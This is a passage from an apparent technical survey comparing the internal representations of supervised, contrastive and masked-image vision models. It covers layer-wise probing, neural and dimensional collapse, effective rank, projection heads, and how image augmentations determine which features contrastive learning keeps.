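A model has a shape bias if it tends to recognise objects by their outlines, and a texture bias if it tends to rely on surface patterns such as fur. Park and colleagues tested for these biases by fitting linear probes to MoCo v3 and SimMIM and applying them to Stylized ImageNet, a set of pictures with altered textures. MoCo v3 relied on shape more than a supervised vision transformer did, and SimMIM relied more on texture.

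SimMIM and MoCo v3 showed a matching difference in spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as the broad form of an object, and high frequencies are fine detail. Across the grid of patch tokens, SimMIM's representations contained more high-frequency variation than MoCo v3's. Adding high-frequency noise to the test images also reduced SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo v3's.

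The difference in objectives may explain this. To reconstruct a missing patch, a model has to predict its texture. MoCo v3 instead learns to match two crops of the same image, which may share little besides the object they show, such as a dog. But MoCo v3 also trains on blurred and recoloured images, which makes texture a less reliable cue, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the augmentations.

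Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, studied spatial frequency in two sizes of CLIP and in DINOv2, which combines DINO's training with masked image modelling. They divided the detail in 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 12 frequency bands and fitted linear models to predict the share of each image's energy in each band from its representation. The average correlation between predicted and true values rose and fell in the same way in all three models:

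| Stage | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DINOv2 ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches before the first block | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Middle of the network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Last block | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Output | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The models differ only at the output, which is computed differently in each. CLIP's output is a linear map of the last block's CLS token. For DINOv2, Kitessa and Zhao used the average of the patch tokens for the blocks, including the last, and the last block's CLS token for the output. The drop from 0.60 to 0.51 may therefore reflect the choice of token more than the objective. The models' training data also differed.

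Kitessa and Zhao measured how well a linear model can recover an image's frequency content from a single vector, while Park and colleagues measured how much a representation varies from patch to patch. Their results therefore don't contradict each other.

### Which layer gives the most useful features?

If the last layers are specific to the training task, features from an earlier layer may work better for other tasks. Park and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each layer and found that SimMIM had higher accuracy than MoCo v3 in the early layers but lower accuracy in the later ones. SimMIM's accuracy fell in the last few layers, which they attribute to its minimal decoder leaving much of the decoding to the end of the encoder.

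BEiT has no separate decoder either, and "Teaching Matters" found that its late layers are more similar to its early layers than to its middle layers, as we would expect if the late layers were returning to local detail. The larger MAE models showed the same pattern, even though they have a separate decoder. CKA charts in *ViT-Split* (2025) suggest that DINOv2, MAE and the segmentation model SAM divide more simply into a group of similar early layers and a group of similar late layers.

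"Teaching Matters" also finds the best layer for each of four tasks, without further training. The table gives each model's best score, with the layer in brackets.

| Model | Naming the object, % correct | Retrieving images of the same landmark, precision | Tracking an object's outline through a video, score | Matching points on two objects, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8 (12) | 0.45 (12) | 0.59 (8) | 28.6 (9) |
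| CLIP | 75.8 (12) | 0.40 (12) | 0.60 (9) | 30.7 (8) |
| DINO | 76.1 (12) | 0.37 (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.3 (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6 (12) | 0.31 (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.9 (9) |
| MAE | 45.2 (12) | 0.15 (10) | 0.54 (12) | 22.7 (11) |
| BEiT | 26.8 (8) | 0.14 (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.1 (8) |

The models differ widely on tasks that involve the whole image and much less on tasks that involve its parts. The last layer is never the best for matching points. The supervised model has an advantage in the first column because it trained on the same labels.

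In MAE, information about an object's class is also spread over several layers. Shekhar and colleagues obtained 67.7% ImageNet accuracy with a linear probe on MAE's final CLS token and 70.1% with a probe on the CLS tokens of all layers. For DINO, using all layers lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 77.2%.

*Perception Encoder* (2025) repeated this kind of analysis with much larger models. It compared DINOv2, a captioning model called AIMv2 and a new contrastive image-text model, PE. As expected, AIMv2 did well on language tasks and DINOv2 on spatial ones, such as estimating depth. PE's middle layers matched or nearly matched both models on these tasks, but on most tasks its performance dropped sharply towards the last layer. Comparing only the models' outputs would have suggested that the contrastive loss had failed to produce spatial features.

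The three models trained on very different amounts of data, from 145 million images for DINOv2 to 7.2 billion for AIMv2. "Perception Encoder" also contains evidence that differences other than the objective matter. It started from ordinary CLIP training and kept the contrastive loss, but changed other parts of the training recipe, for example by raising the image resolution in stages. The best layer's object detection score rose by almost ten points, while the last layer's score stopped improving early in this series of changes. The middle layers can thus change a great deal even when the objective stays the same.

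### Combining the losses and adding labels

If masked modelling mostly shapes early layers and contrastive learning late ones, a network might benefit from both. Park and colleagues trained a vision transformer on a weighted sum of the two losses:

loss = (1 − λ) · SimMIM loss + λ · MoCo loss

With λ = 0.2, the combined model's early layers behaved like SimMIM's, with high frequencies and attention that depended on the token, and its late layers behaved like MoCo v3's. It scored 68.8% on a test of naming plant and animal species, compared with 62.1% for SimMIM and 66.2% for MoCo v3. It was also the best of the three at labelling every pixel in a scene.

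Fine-tuning the whole network on labels reduces the differences between models trained with different objectives. Shekhar and colleagues found that a fine-tuned MAE closely resembled a MoCo v3 trained without labels. Fine-tuning moved the attention layers from among the least similar to among the most similar. Adding earlier layers to a probe on the final layer also no longer improved its performance.

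Some differences remain after fine-tuning. Park and colleagues found that MoCo v3 still relied more on shape than SimMIM, though by a smaller margin. They also reset some blocks to random weights before fine-tuning. Resetting early blocks harmed SimMIM more, and resetting late blocks harmed MoCo v3 more, but they ran this test only once.

### Which differences survive matched data?

Masked image modelling and view matching diverge in early layers even when the models share an architecture and train on the same ImageNet photographs, so neither the architecture nor the data can explain the split. The models' augmentations and training schedules did differ, which accounts for some of the differences in performance. DINO's frozen features were better than MAE's for detecting objects, but when Shekhar and colleagues trained DINO without its additional small crops, MAE scored slightly higher, 30.3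 to 30.0.

The evidence linking the scattered attention of CLIP and the supervised model to their objectives is weaker. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images and the supervised model on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, while the self-supervised models were trained only on the standard ImageNet. "Teaching Matters" suggests that the pattern may be a sign of overfitting, since it was weaker in models that divide images into fewer, larger patches.

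Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared CLIP, DINO and MAE models of about a billion parameters, trained on the same web data. The training sets probably don't match exactly, since the names of the released models suggest 2.5 billion images for CLIP and 2 billion for the others. They tested whether a model represents a photograph of a horse and a picture of the printed word "horse" similarly. To do this, they trained a linear classifier to recognize the categories in photographs and tested it on pictures of words, or the reverse.

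A classifier could recognise objects in photographs from the representations of CLIP, DINO and MAE, and could recognise printed words from somewhat deeper layers. Only CLIP linked the photographs to the words, and only in roughly the last tenth of its depth. In DINO and MAE, transfer between the two stayed near chance at every layer. With the data roughly matched, language supervision therefore made its clearest difference at the end of the network.

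Other differences between CLIP and self-supervised models disappear in the middle layers. *Sophon* (2026) used linear probes to test whether models represent spatial direction, such as left or right. CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP all reached about 85%, with the information concentrated in layers 11 to 20. Linking that information to words is harder. Karki and colleagues found that CLIP was much worse at matching images to printed phrases such as "apple right of banana" than to phrases about the number of objects.

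Whether information about text persists into a model's late layers appears to depend on data and scale as well as the objective. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) found this information in the earlier layers of supervised, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, but it persisted to the final layers only in CLIP and DINOv3. DINOv3 is trained without language supervision, so captions are not necessary to retain it.

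Karki and colleagues examined the effect of data by comparing existing DINO models, including some trained on images selected because they contained text. The standard 2-billion-parameter DINO became worse at recognising words in its last layers. Training on the text-rich images corrected this but only slightly improved the transfer between words and photographs. Increasing DINO's size from 300 million to 2 billion parameters on the same images also had little effect on that transfer. A 7-billion-parameter DINO trained on 8 billion images showed clear transfer in its deep layers, but because both the model and its training set were larger, the comparison doesn't establish which was responsible.

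## Why do classifiers collapse onto class averages while self-supervised models lose dimensions?

Networks discard a lot of information in their last layers, where representations differ most between objectives. A classifier can lower its loss by giving every image of a class the same representation, because differences within a class don't help to predict the label. Contrastive training has to keep different images apart, but it can do so in fewer dimensions than the layer has, leaving the rest unused.

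### Neural collapse

Cross-entropy is still above zero when a classifier labels every training image correctly. A probability of 0.9 on the right label gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.99 gives 0.01, so training can go on lowering the loss after the last error has gone. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in 480 networks, using three convolutional architectures and seven image datasets with equal numbers of images per class. Four things happened in the last layer before the output:

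1. The features of each training image moved towards the average for its class, until variation within classes almost vanished.
2. The class averages, measured from the average of all images, became equally long and equally far apart.
3. The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as the class average.
4. The network came to choose whichever class had the nearest average.

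The second property fixes the angle between any two class averages. Give each of the C averages a length of 1 and let c be the cosine between any two. The averages sum to zero, because they start from their common centre, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

C + C(C − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −1/(C − 1)

For ten classes, c is −1/9, or about −0.11, which is an angle of about 96 degrees. Ten directions cannot all be further apart than this. The ten averages span only nine dimensions because they sum to zero. This is true however wide the layer is, so a fully collapsed ResNet-50 would use 9 of its 2,048 dimensions for ten classes, and 999 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Collapse also removes similarities between classes, so the cat average is as far from the dog average as from the lorry average.

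Cross-entropy favours this arrangement because the loss on an image is larger when the score for the right class has a smaller lead over the others. Training therefore acts most strongly on images at the edge of their class and on the classes that lie closest together. Scaling up all the scores would also lower the loss, but weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, limits this. The network then has to lower the loss by changing the angles between classes, and placing one pair closer together than the rest raises the loss for that pair by more than it lowers the loss elsewhere.

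That explanation is an intuition, and the proofs came in stages. Papyan and colleagues showed that the first two properties imply the other two for the classifier with the widest margin between classes. Gradient descent on cross-entropy leads to this classifier if the features are fixed. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) gives a proof for full networks of these two common types.

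### Does training always reach neural collapse?

Whether training reaches an optimum depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks more than 3,900 times. Neural collapse appeared with two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam, but not with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling the step for each weight, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately.

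In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues on pictures of clothing, variation within classes relative to variation between them ended at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. They also tracked a simpler quantity, the sum of the output weights, which must be zero if the class averages sum to zero and the weights line up with them. Their measure of this sum fell by 81% during training with Adam but grew with AdamW. They proved that this measure cannot reach zero in a simplified version of AdamW.

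Vision transformers are usually trained with AdamW, so supervised ones may be less collapsed than the theory suggests, although these experiments didn't include any. Two networks with the same loss function can differ in last-layer geometry for reasons unrelated to the objective. Zhao and colleagues found different degrees of collapse even between two SGD runs that reached almost the same training loss and differed only in momentum, which carries over part of each previous step.

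Collapse on the training images doesn't fully carry over to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse test accuracy. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, continuing to train after training error reached zero raised test accuracy by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but on ImageNet it lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 1.0 point and the DenseNet's by 2.7.

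### Dimensional collapse

Contrastive learning pushes the outputs for different images apart. This prevents complete collapse, where all outputs are equal, but it can still leave some of the available dimensions unused. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 passes and measured how much its 128-number outputs varied along each of 128 perpendicular directions. A number of these variances, which are the singular values of the outputs' covariance matrix, had fallen to practically zero.

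Jing and colleagues identified two causes. The first is strong augmentation. In a network with a single linear layer W, InfoNCE changes the weights at the rate

dW/dt = W(D − A)

where D measures the spread between different images and A the spread between views of the same image, both weighted by how much each pair contributes to the loss. Suppose that, along one direction, D is 1 and A is 1.5, and both stay fixed. The weights for that direction shrink as e^(−0.5t), and by t = 10 less than 1% of their original size remains. The network gains more by ignoring the direction, which makes matching views agree, than by using it to separate images.

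The second cause, implicit regularisation, operates even when augmentation is weak, but it requires at least two layers. Training tends to align the layers, so that each direction passes through one singular value in the first layer, σ₁, and one in the second, σ₂. The first then grows at the rate

dσ₁/dt = σ₁ · σ₂² · x

with x the value of D − A along that direction, and σ₂ follows the same rule with the roles reversed. If both are 1, the growth rate is x. If both are 0.1, it is 0.001x. A direction that starts ten times weaker therefore grows a thousand times more slowly, and stays small while the strong ones take over. With a single layer, it would grow only ten times more slowly, and the ratio between the two would not change.

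Both derivations use linear networks and random noise as the augmentation. Jing and colleagues say that in a nonlinear network, whether an augmentation is strong would depend on its variance and on other factors, including what the network can represent.

### Effective rank

The ordinary rank of a set of outputs counts the directions with any variation at all, however slight. Effective rank also takes into account how evenly the variation is spread. With σ for the singular values of the table of outputs,

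p_k = σ_k / Σσ, and effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

If a four-dimensional representation has singular values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, dividing each by their sum gives shares p of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The terms −p log p are 0.179, 0.230, 0.150 and 0.150, which add up to 0.708, and exp(0.708) is 2.03.

| Singular values | Ordinary rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
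| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 2.03 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses the term "soft collapse" for cases like the second row, where the rank is formally full but the representation is effectively low-dimensional. In complete collapse, the effective rank is 1, since every output is the same vector. (If one first subtracts the average output, nothing is left to measure.)

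A classifier with full neural collapse on ten classes has an effective rank of 9 after centring, however wide the layer. So classifiers lose dimensions too, but the number of classes determines how many they keep, and all of those carry equal variance. In a self-supervised model, the number of dimensions kept depends on things like the augmentations and the depth of the network, and there is no reason to expect them to carry equal variance.

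How a method prevents complete collapse also affects the effective rank. In experiments with five seeds, *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) found that the effective rank stayed low when training only matched views. Adding a contrastive term raised it but did not keep it steady, while an explicit penalty on collapse usually kept it steady. The penalty failed in one combination, apparently because its gradient was too weak to counter the rest of the loss. Changing the form of the output can also help. On CIFAR-100, a variational version of SimCLR in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) had nearly twice as many dominant directions as the ordinary version.

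### Why does the projection head protect the encoder?

Jing and colleagues measured the collapse in the output of SimCLR's projection head, which researchers discard after training. The encoder's 2,048-number representation, which feeds into the head, kept its dimensions. When the team trained SimCLR without a head, the encoder's representation collapsed, and a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 66.5% to 51.5%. With a single linear layer as the head, accuracy was 61.1%.

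The encoder's last layer could learn the same map as a linear head, so Jing and colleagues tested restricted heads to find out why adding one helps. A head that could only rotate the representation gave 52.2% accuracy, hardly better than no head. A fixed head that passed on only some directions gave 62.3%, slightly better than a trainable linear head. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping part of the representation out of the loss.

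Jing and colleagues then removed the head and applied the loss to only the first part of the encoder's output, which gave 62.7%. The rest of the output remained useful because the residual connection fills it from the layer before, where training still reaches every dimension. They say their theory can't fully explain why a nonlinear head does better still.

*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of rank mainly to the layer that feeds directly into the loss function. That layer is in the projection head if the network has one, and is otherwise the encoder's last layer. The analysis again treats the layers as linear, but a remedy based on it worked in full networks. Penalising uneven weights in that one layer improved SimCLR by more than a percentage point on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and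 worked better than applying a similar penalty to every layer.

### Class separation makes features less transferable

If a classifier discards differences within its classes, its features should be worse for tasks that need those differences. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine supervised losses, eight networks for each. The data and architecture were the same throughout, though they tuned the settings for each loss separately. They measured class separation as

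R² = 1 − (average distance within classes / average distance overall)

using cosine distance. Full neural collapse would give an R² of 1. The table shows four of the losses. The last three columns give the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the frozen features to recognise dishes, models of car, and breeds of cat and dog.

| Loss | ImageNet, % | R² | Food, % | Cars, % | Pets, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
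| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing (less extreme targets) | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Cosine softmax (scores based on angles only) | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. Ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy and the most transferable features. Its class separation of 0.349 was far from full collapse, but Papyan and colleagues trained for longer than many practitioners do.

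A second experiment changed only the temperature of the cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but R² rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. So even networks whose objectives differ by a single number can perform equally well on their training task and still have very different features.

Greater class separation sometimes helps. Slightly more separation than cross-entropy provides worked best on the pets dataset, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Highly separated features were also better for relearning the ImageNet classes from 40,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues describe such features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. They suggest that larger datasets with more classes might weaken the trade-off, which may explain why the literature disagrees. Zhao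 and colleagues cite work by Galanti et al. (2021) in which neural collapse improved transfer.

The choice of loss affected only about the last third of the network, as measured by CKA. Fine-tuning changes those layers a great deal anyway, and the choice hardly mattered afterward. Average accuracy over eight tasks was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that collapse helps a network recognise images that belong to none of its classes. Across the layers of one network, the degree of collapse had a correlation of 0.77 with detecting such images and −0.60 with transfer. The layers also differ in depth, which may explain part of these correlations. To get both good detection and good transfer, Harun and colleagues put a projection head, which also protects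 self-supervised networks, between the encoder and the classifier. They then encouraged collapse in the head and penalised it in the encoder.

### Can rank predict which self-supervised model is best?

Engineers usually choose the settings for self-supervised training by testing the results on labelled images, even though self-supervision is partly meant to avoid the need for labels. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes choosing the run with the highest effective rank, measured on the projection head's outputs for 25,600 training images. The reasoning is that a linear classifier can't add dimensions to its input, so a low-rank representation limits how many classes the classifier can fit.

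Choosing runs by rank was tested on 110 models from five methods, including SimCLR, VICReg and DINO, all with a ResNet-50 encoder. On average, the runs chosen this way were less than half a percentage point worse on ImageNet than those chosen with labels. When the models were trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, choosing by rank led to a VICReg setting within 0.1 points of the best, but to a SimCLR temperature 1.5 points worse than the best.

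A high rank is necessary for good performance but does not guarantee it. A network that gave every image a random output would have nearly full rank and be useless, and some of Garrido and colleagues' full-rank runs performed badly. The VICReg model with the highest rank was not the most accurate on cars. On satellite images, all the models were so close in accuracy that rank predicted little. In theory, the benefit of a higher rank also levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

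Garrido and colleagues warn against using rank to compare different methods, since other factors also affect performance. Comparing a classifier with a self-supervised model would be even less informative, because a ten-class classifier can have an effective rank of 9 and be excellent at its task. A later measure, LiDAR, compares the variation between images with the variation between views of the same image, so random variation between views should no longer raise a model's score. *IConE* (2026) uses LiDAR alongside effective rank.

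### Contrastive learning with labels and hard negatives

Supervised contrastive learning treats two images as a matching pair if they have the same class label. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, proved that neural collapse minimises this loss when the classes are equally common, the outputs have a length of at most 1 and there are at least C − 1 dimensions. The similarity of a matching pair can't exceed 1, and the average similarity between different classes can't fall below −1/(C − 1), for the same reason as in a classifier. Because the loss is convex, it can only increase when similarities vary around that average.

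A similar result has been proved for contrastive learning without labels, but the proof also assumes that the two views in a pair are as unrelated as two random pictures from the same class, which isn't true of two crops of one photograph. In a test on artificial data with three classes, training without labelled negatives (the non-matching examples) reached neural collapse when the two members of each pair were drawn from the same class, but not when they were noisy copies of one example.

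Neural collapse was harder to reach on real images. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 99 output dimensions on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, starting from random weights. With labels, neural collapse would have given the lowest possible loss, 0.3105, but training stopped at 0.3384, and the class averages had collapsed into fewer dimensions than neural collapse requires.

Hard negatives, which are non-matching images that the network already represents as similar, largely closed the gap. Jiang and colleagues chose them with probability proportional to exp(βs), where s is the similarity. At β = 5, an image with a similarity of 0.8 is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of 0.2. With this setting, the loss fell to 0.3106, and classification accuracy was more than 40 points higher than with random negatives. At β = 2, the loss was 0.3603, higher than without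 hard negatives. Without labels, very hard negatives caused a different problem because the most similar images often belong to the same class.

The starting weights also mattered. When Jiang and colleagues began from a network that was already close to neural collapse, ordinary contrastive training kept it there, with or without labelled negatives, and dimensional collapse was negligible. They conclude that Jing and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, because the same loss can lead to either neural collapse or dimensional collapse. Without a limit on the length of the outputs, no setting reached neural collapse and all of them lost dimensions.

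No setting reached neural collapse with SimCLR's own augmentations, which make each pair from a single photograph, even with labelled negatives. This may be good for transfer. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) treats the loss of all variation within classes as a fault and derives training settings that preserve some of that variation.

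## How does the choice of image augmentations decide what a contrastive model encodes?

SimCLR creates both views in a matching pair from one photograph, so all the differences between them come from the augmentations. Encoding these differences tends to raise the contrastive loss, while encoding information that both views share can help to identify the match, though the encoder does not always have to keep this information.

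Suppose two flower species have the same shape, but one is yellow and the other purple. With colour jitter, one view of a yellow flower may come out orange and the other green. In the earlier InfoNCE example, the matching views had a similarity of 0.9 and the loss was 0.31. If encoding colour lowers that similarity to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.60, so training favours an encoder that ignores colour and therefore can't tell the two species apart. Without jitter, both views would be yellow, and colour would help the encoder distinguish them from views of purple flowers.

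*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found the same effect with real flowers. Stronger colour jitter left less information about colour in the representations and lowered accuracy at recognising flowers and food. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) replaced the usual jitter with more realistic colour changes, which improved accuracy on tasks where colour matters.

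### Why does SimCLR need both cropping and colour distortion?

Colour distortion helps greatly on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR with augmentations individually and in pairs. Because ImageNet photographs vary in size, they first cropped every image, then applied the augmentations being tested to only one of the two copies. This lowered accuracy overall but let them study the other augmentations separately from cropping.

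No single augmentation produced good representations, even though the network could match the views almost perfectly. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) quotes linear probe accuracies of 18.8% with colour distortion alone and 56.3% with cropping and colour distortion. Chen and colleagues suspected that cropping alone lets the network match views by their colours. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart, so the network can find the match without recognising any object.

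That doesn't explain why colour distortion fails without cropping. "An Augmentation-Aware Theory" suggests that augmentations also help by making different images of the same class look alike. Crops of two dogs may both contain only fur, and changing their brightness can make them much more similar. The same change has less effect on whole photographs that contain fur, grass and sky.

The best set of augmentations, like the best strength of colour distortion, depends on the objective. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a supervised network reached its highest accuracy, 77.1%, with AutoAugment, a set of augmentations found using supervised learning. SimCLR reached only 61.1% with AutoAugment, compared with 64.5% with cropping, strong colour distortion and blur.

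The encoder keeps some information about what the augmentations change, because the projection head discards much of it instead. Chen and colleagues added random rotations to SimCLR's training, then trained a small network to predict which rotation had been applied. The network was right 67.6% of the time when given the encoder's output and 25.6% of the time when given the head's, compared with 25% for guessing.

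### What makes two views good?

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, answered this using mutual information, I(v₁; v₂), which measures how much one view reveals about the other. For an image x and a task with label y, the best views

minimise I(v₁; v₂), subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

Suppose a photograph contains 2 bits of information about which of four species it shows and 3 bits about the background. The best views for identifying the species share only the 2 species bits. If the views share all 5 bits, the encoder can also encode the background, and if they share only 1 species bit, it can't learn to distinguish all four species.

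As predicted, accuracy first rose and then fell as the views shared less information. Tian and colleagues used pairs of 64-pixel patches as views and increased the distance between them from 64 to 384 pixels. Accuracy on two image datasets peaked at 128 pixels. Accuracy on ImageNet also peaked at an intermediate strength of colour jitter.

The rule is hard to apply without knowing the task. When Tian and colleagues trained a network to produce views with little shared information, it usually removed too much of that information, and results varied widely between runs. Adding 5,000 labelled images largely solved both problems.

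They also made videos of a digit moving over a photograph, to control what the two views shared. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a single image that matched a later frame only in chosen respects. With ten digits and ten classes of background, random guessing would give an error of about 90% on either.

| Shared by the two views | Digit error, % | Background error, % | Error in locating the digit, pixels |
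|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 4.0 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2 | 53.9 | 16.3 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

In the first three rows, the network mostly learned whatever the views shared, but in the last three it learned one shared factor and largely ignored the others.

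### Does contrastive learning recover exactly what the augmentations leave unchanged?

Under certain assumptions, it does. The proof comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They treat an image as a function of two groups of factors, x = f(c, s). The content c is whatever the augmentations never change, and the style s is whatever they can change. The theorem concerns an encoder g that minimises

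average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is an augmented version of x, and the entropy H measures how spread out the outputs are. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of non-matching images grows. The theorem states that g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, so the output contains all of the content and nothing else.

To see why, suppose there are two content factors and the output is a point in a square with sides of length 1. Entropy is highest, at 0, when the outputs fill the square evenly. An encoder that responded to style would give different outputs for the two views, which would make the first term of the loss positive. An encoder that used only one content factor would place all its outputs on a curve, so their entropy would be minus infinity. To reach the minimum loss of 0, the encoder must use both content factors and no style.

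The theorem doesn't require the factors to be independent, but it does assume that:

- f is smooth and invertible, so the image determines every factor;
- the factors vary continuously, and essentially all combinations of values can occur;
- each style factor has some chance of changing, and can then take any value in some range around the original;
- the output has as many dimensions as there are content factors;
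- training has unlimited data and finds the best possible encoder.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR's loss, using either ordinary augmentations or pairs of images in which they had changed the scene itself. The table shows how well they could predict three factors from the network's output, where 1 is the best possible score.

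| Difference between the views | Object class | Spotlight position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| New hues in the scene | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| New positions in the scene | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| New positions and hues in the scene | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

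Changing the scene gave almost exactly the results the theorem predicts, but ordinary augmentations did not. Neither cropping nor colour distortion changes the object's class, yet with either one alone the network lost most of the information about the class. With crops alone, it kept the background hue perfectly, the kind of shortcut Chen and colleagues suspected in SimCLR. Using both augmentations recovered the class, but the spotlight's position also remained partly readable, even though cropping shifts it.

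Several assumptions fail here. Object class is not continuous, and an augmentation often changes several factors together. Colour distortion also produces colour combinations that never occur in the original images, and the network can use whatever the distortion leaves unchanged instead of class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to design an augmentation that leaves a specific factor unchanged.

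### Why do models ignore information that both views share?

Feature suppression occurs when a model uses some of the features that would help with its task and ignores the rest. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that an encoder can do this and still minimise the InfoNCE loss. In their setting, an encoder can spread its outputs evenly over all the available space using a single feature, such as colour, so one that uses only colour and one that uses only shape can both reach the lowest possible loss.

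This doesn't contradict the theorem on content and style, which assumes the output has a dimension for every content factor. Robinson and colleagues consider outputs with only enough dimensions for one feature. In practice, nobody knows how many content factors a photograph has.

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured suppression by placing two handwritten digits on a canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained some ResNet-18s with SimCLR and others with labels, using the same images and augmentations, so this is close to a matched comparison. The table gives linear probe accuracy on the small digit.

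| Width of the other digit | Supervised, % | SimCLR, temperature 0.2, % | SimCLR, temperature 0.05, % | Untrained, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 16.5 |
| 50 pixels | 99.2 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 pixels | 99.1 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 16.6 |
| 80 pixels | 99.0 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 16.5 |

SimCLR could solve its training task using the large digit alone, and its accuracy on the small digit fell almost to that of an untrained network. In another test, Chen, Luo and Li overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs. As the number of different digits grew, SimCLR became better at recognising them and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. A supervised network's accuracy on the objects hardly changed.

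Chen, Luo and Li also attached a random number to each image, identical in both views. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning about the picture. With 10 bits there are 1,024 possible numbers, so in a batch of 512 images, each image shares its number with an average of only about 0.5 others. The number alone is therefore nearly enough to match an image's two views. Each extra bit halves that average, and the batch would have to double to restore it. The added bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing its input. They acknowledge that their images are not fully realistic.

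Making the matching task harder changes which features a model learns, often improving some at the expense of others. Robinson and colleagues trained SimCLR on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. At high temperatures it learned colour well but shape and texture poorly, and low temperatures reversed this pattern. A lower loss also went with better recognition of colour but worse recognition of shape and texture. Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes matching outputs less similar and non-matching outputs more similar, then computes a second loss. Training on both losses encourages the encoder to use additional features. It reduced the tendency for some features to suppress others, and improved results on photographs and medical images.

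Suppression also affects models that learn from captions. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links it to cases where CLIP produces very similar outputs for images with different meanings. Adding a reconstruction loss can help, but according to the paper, this takes too much compute at CLIP's scale.

### Can a model keep what augmentations remove?

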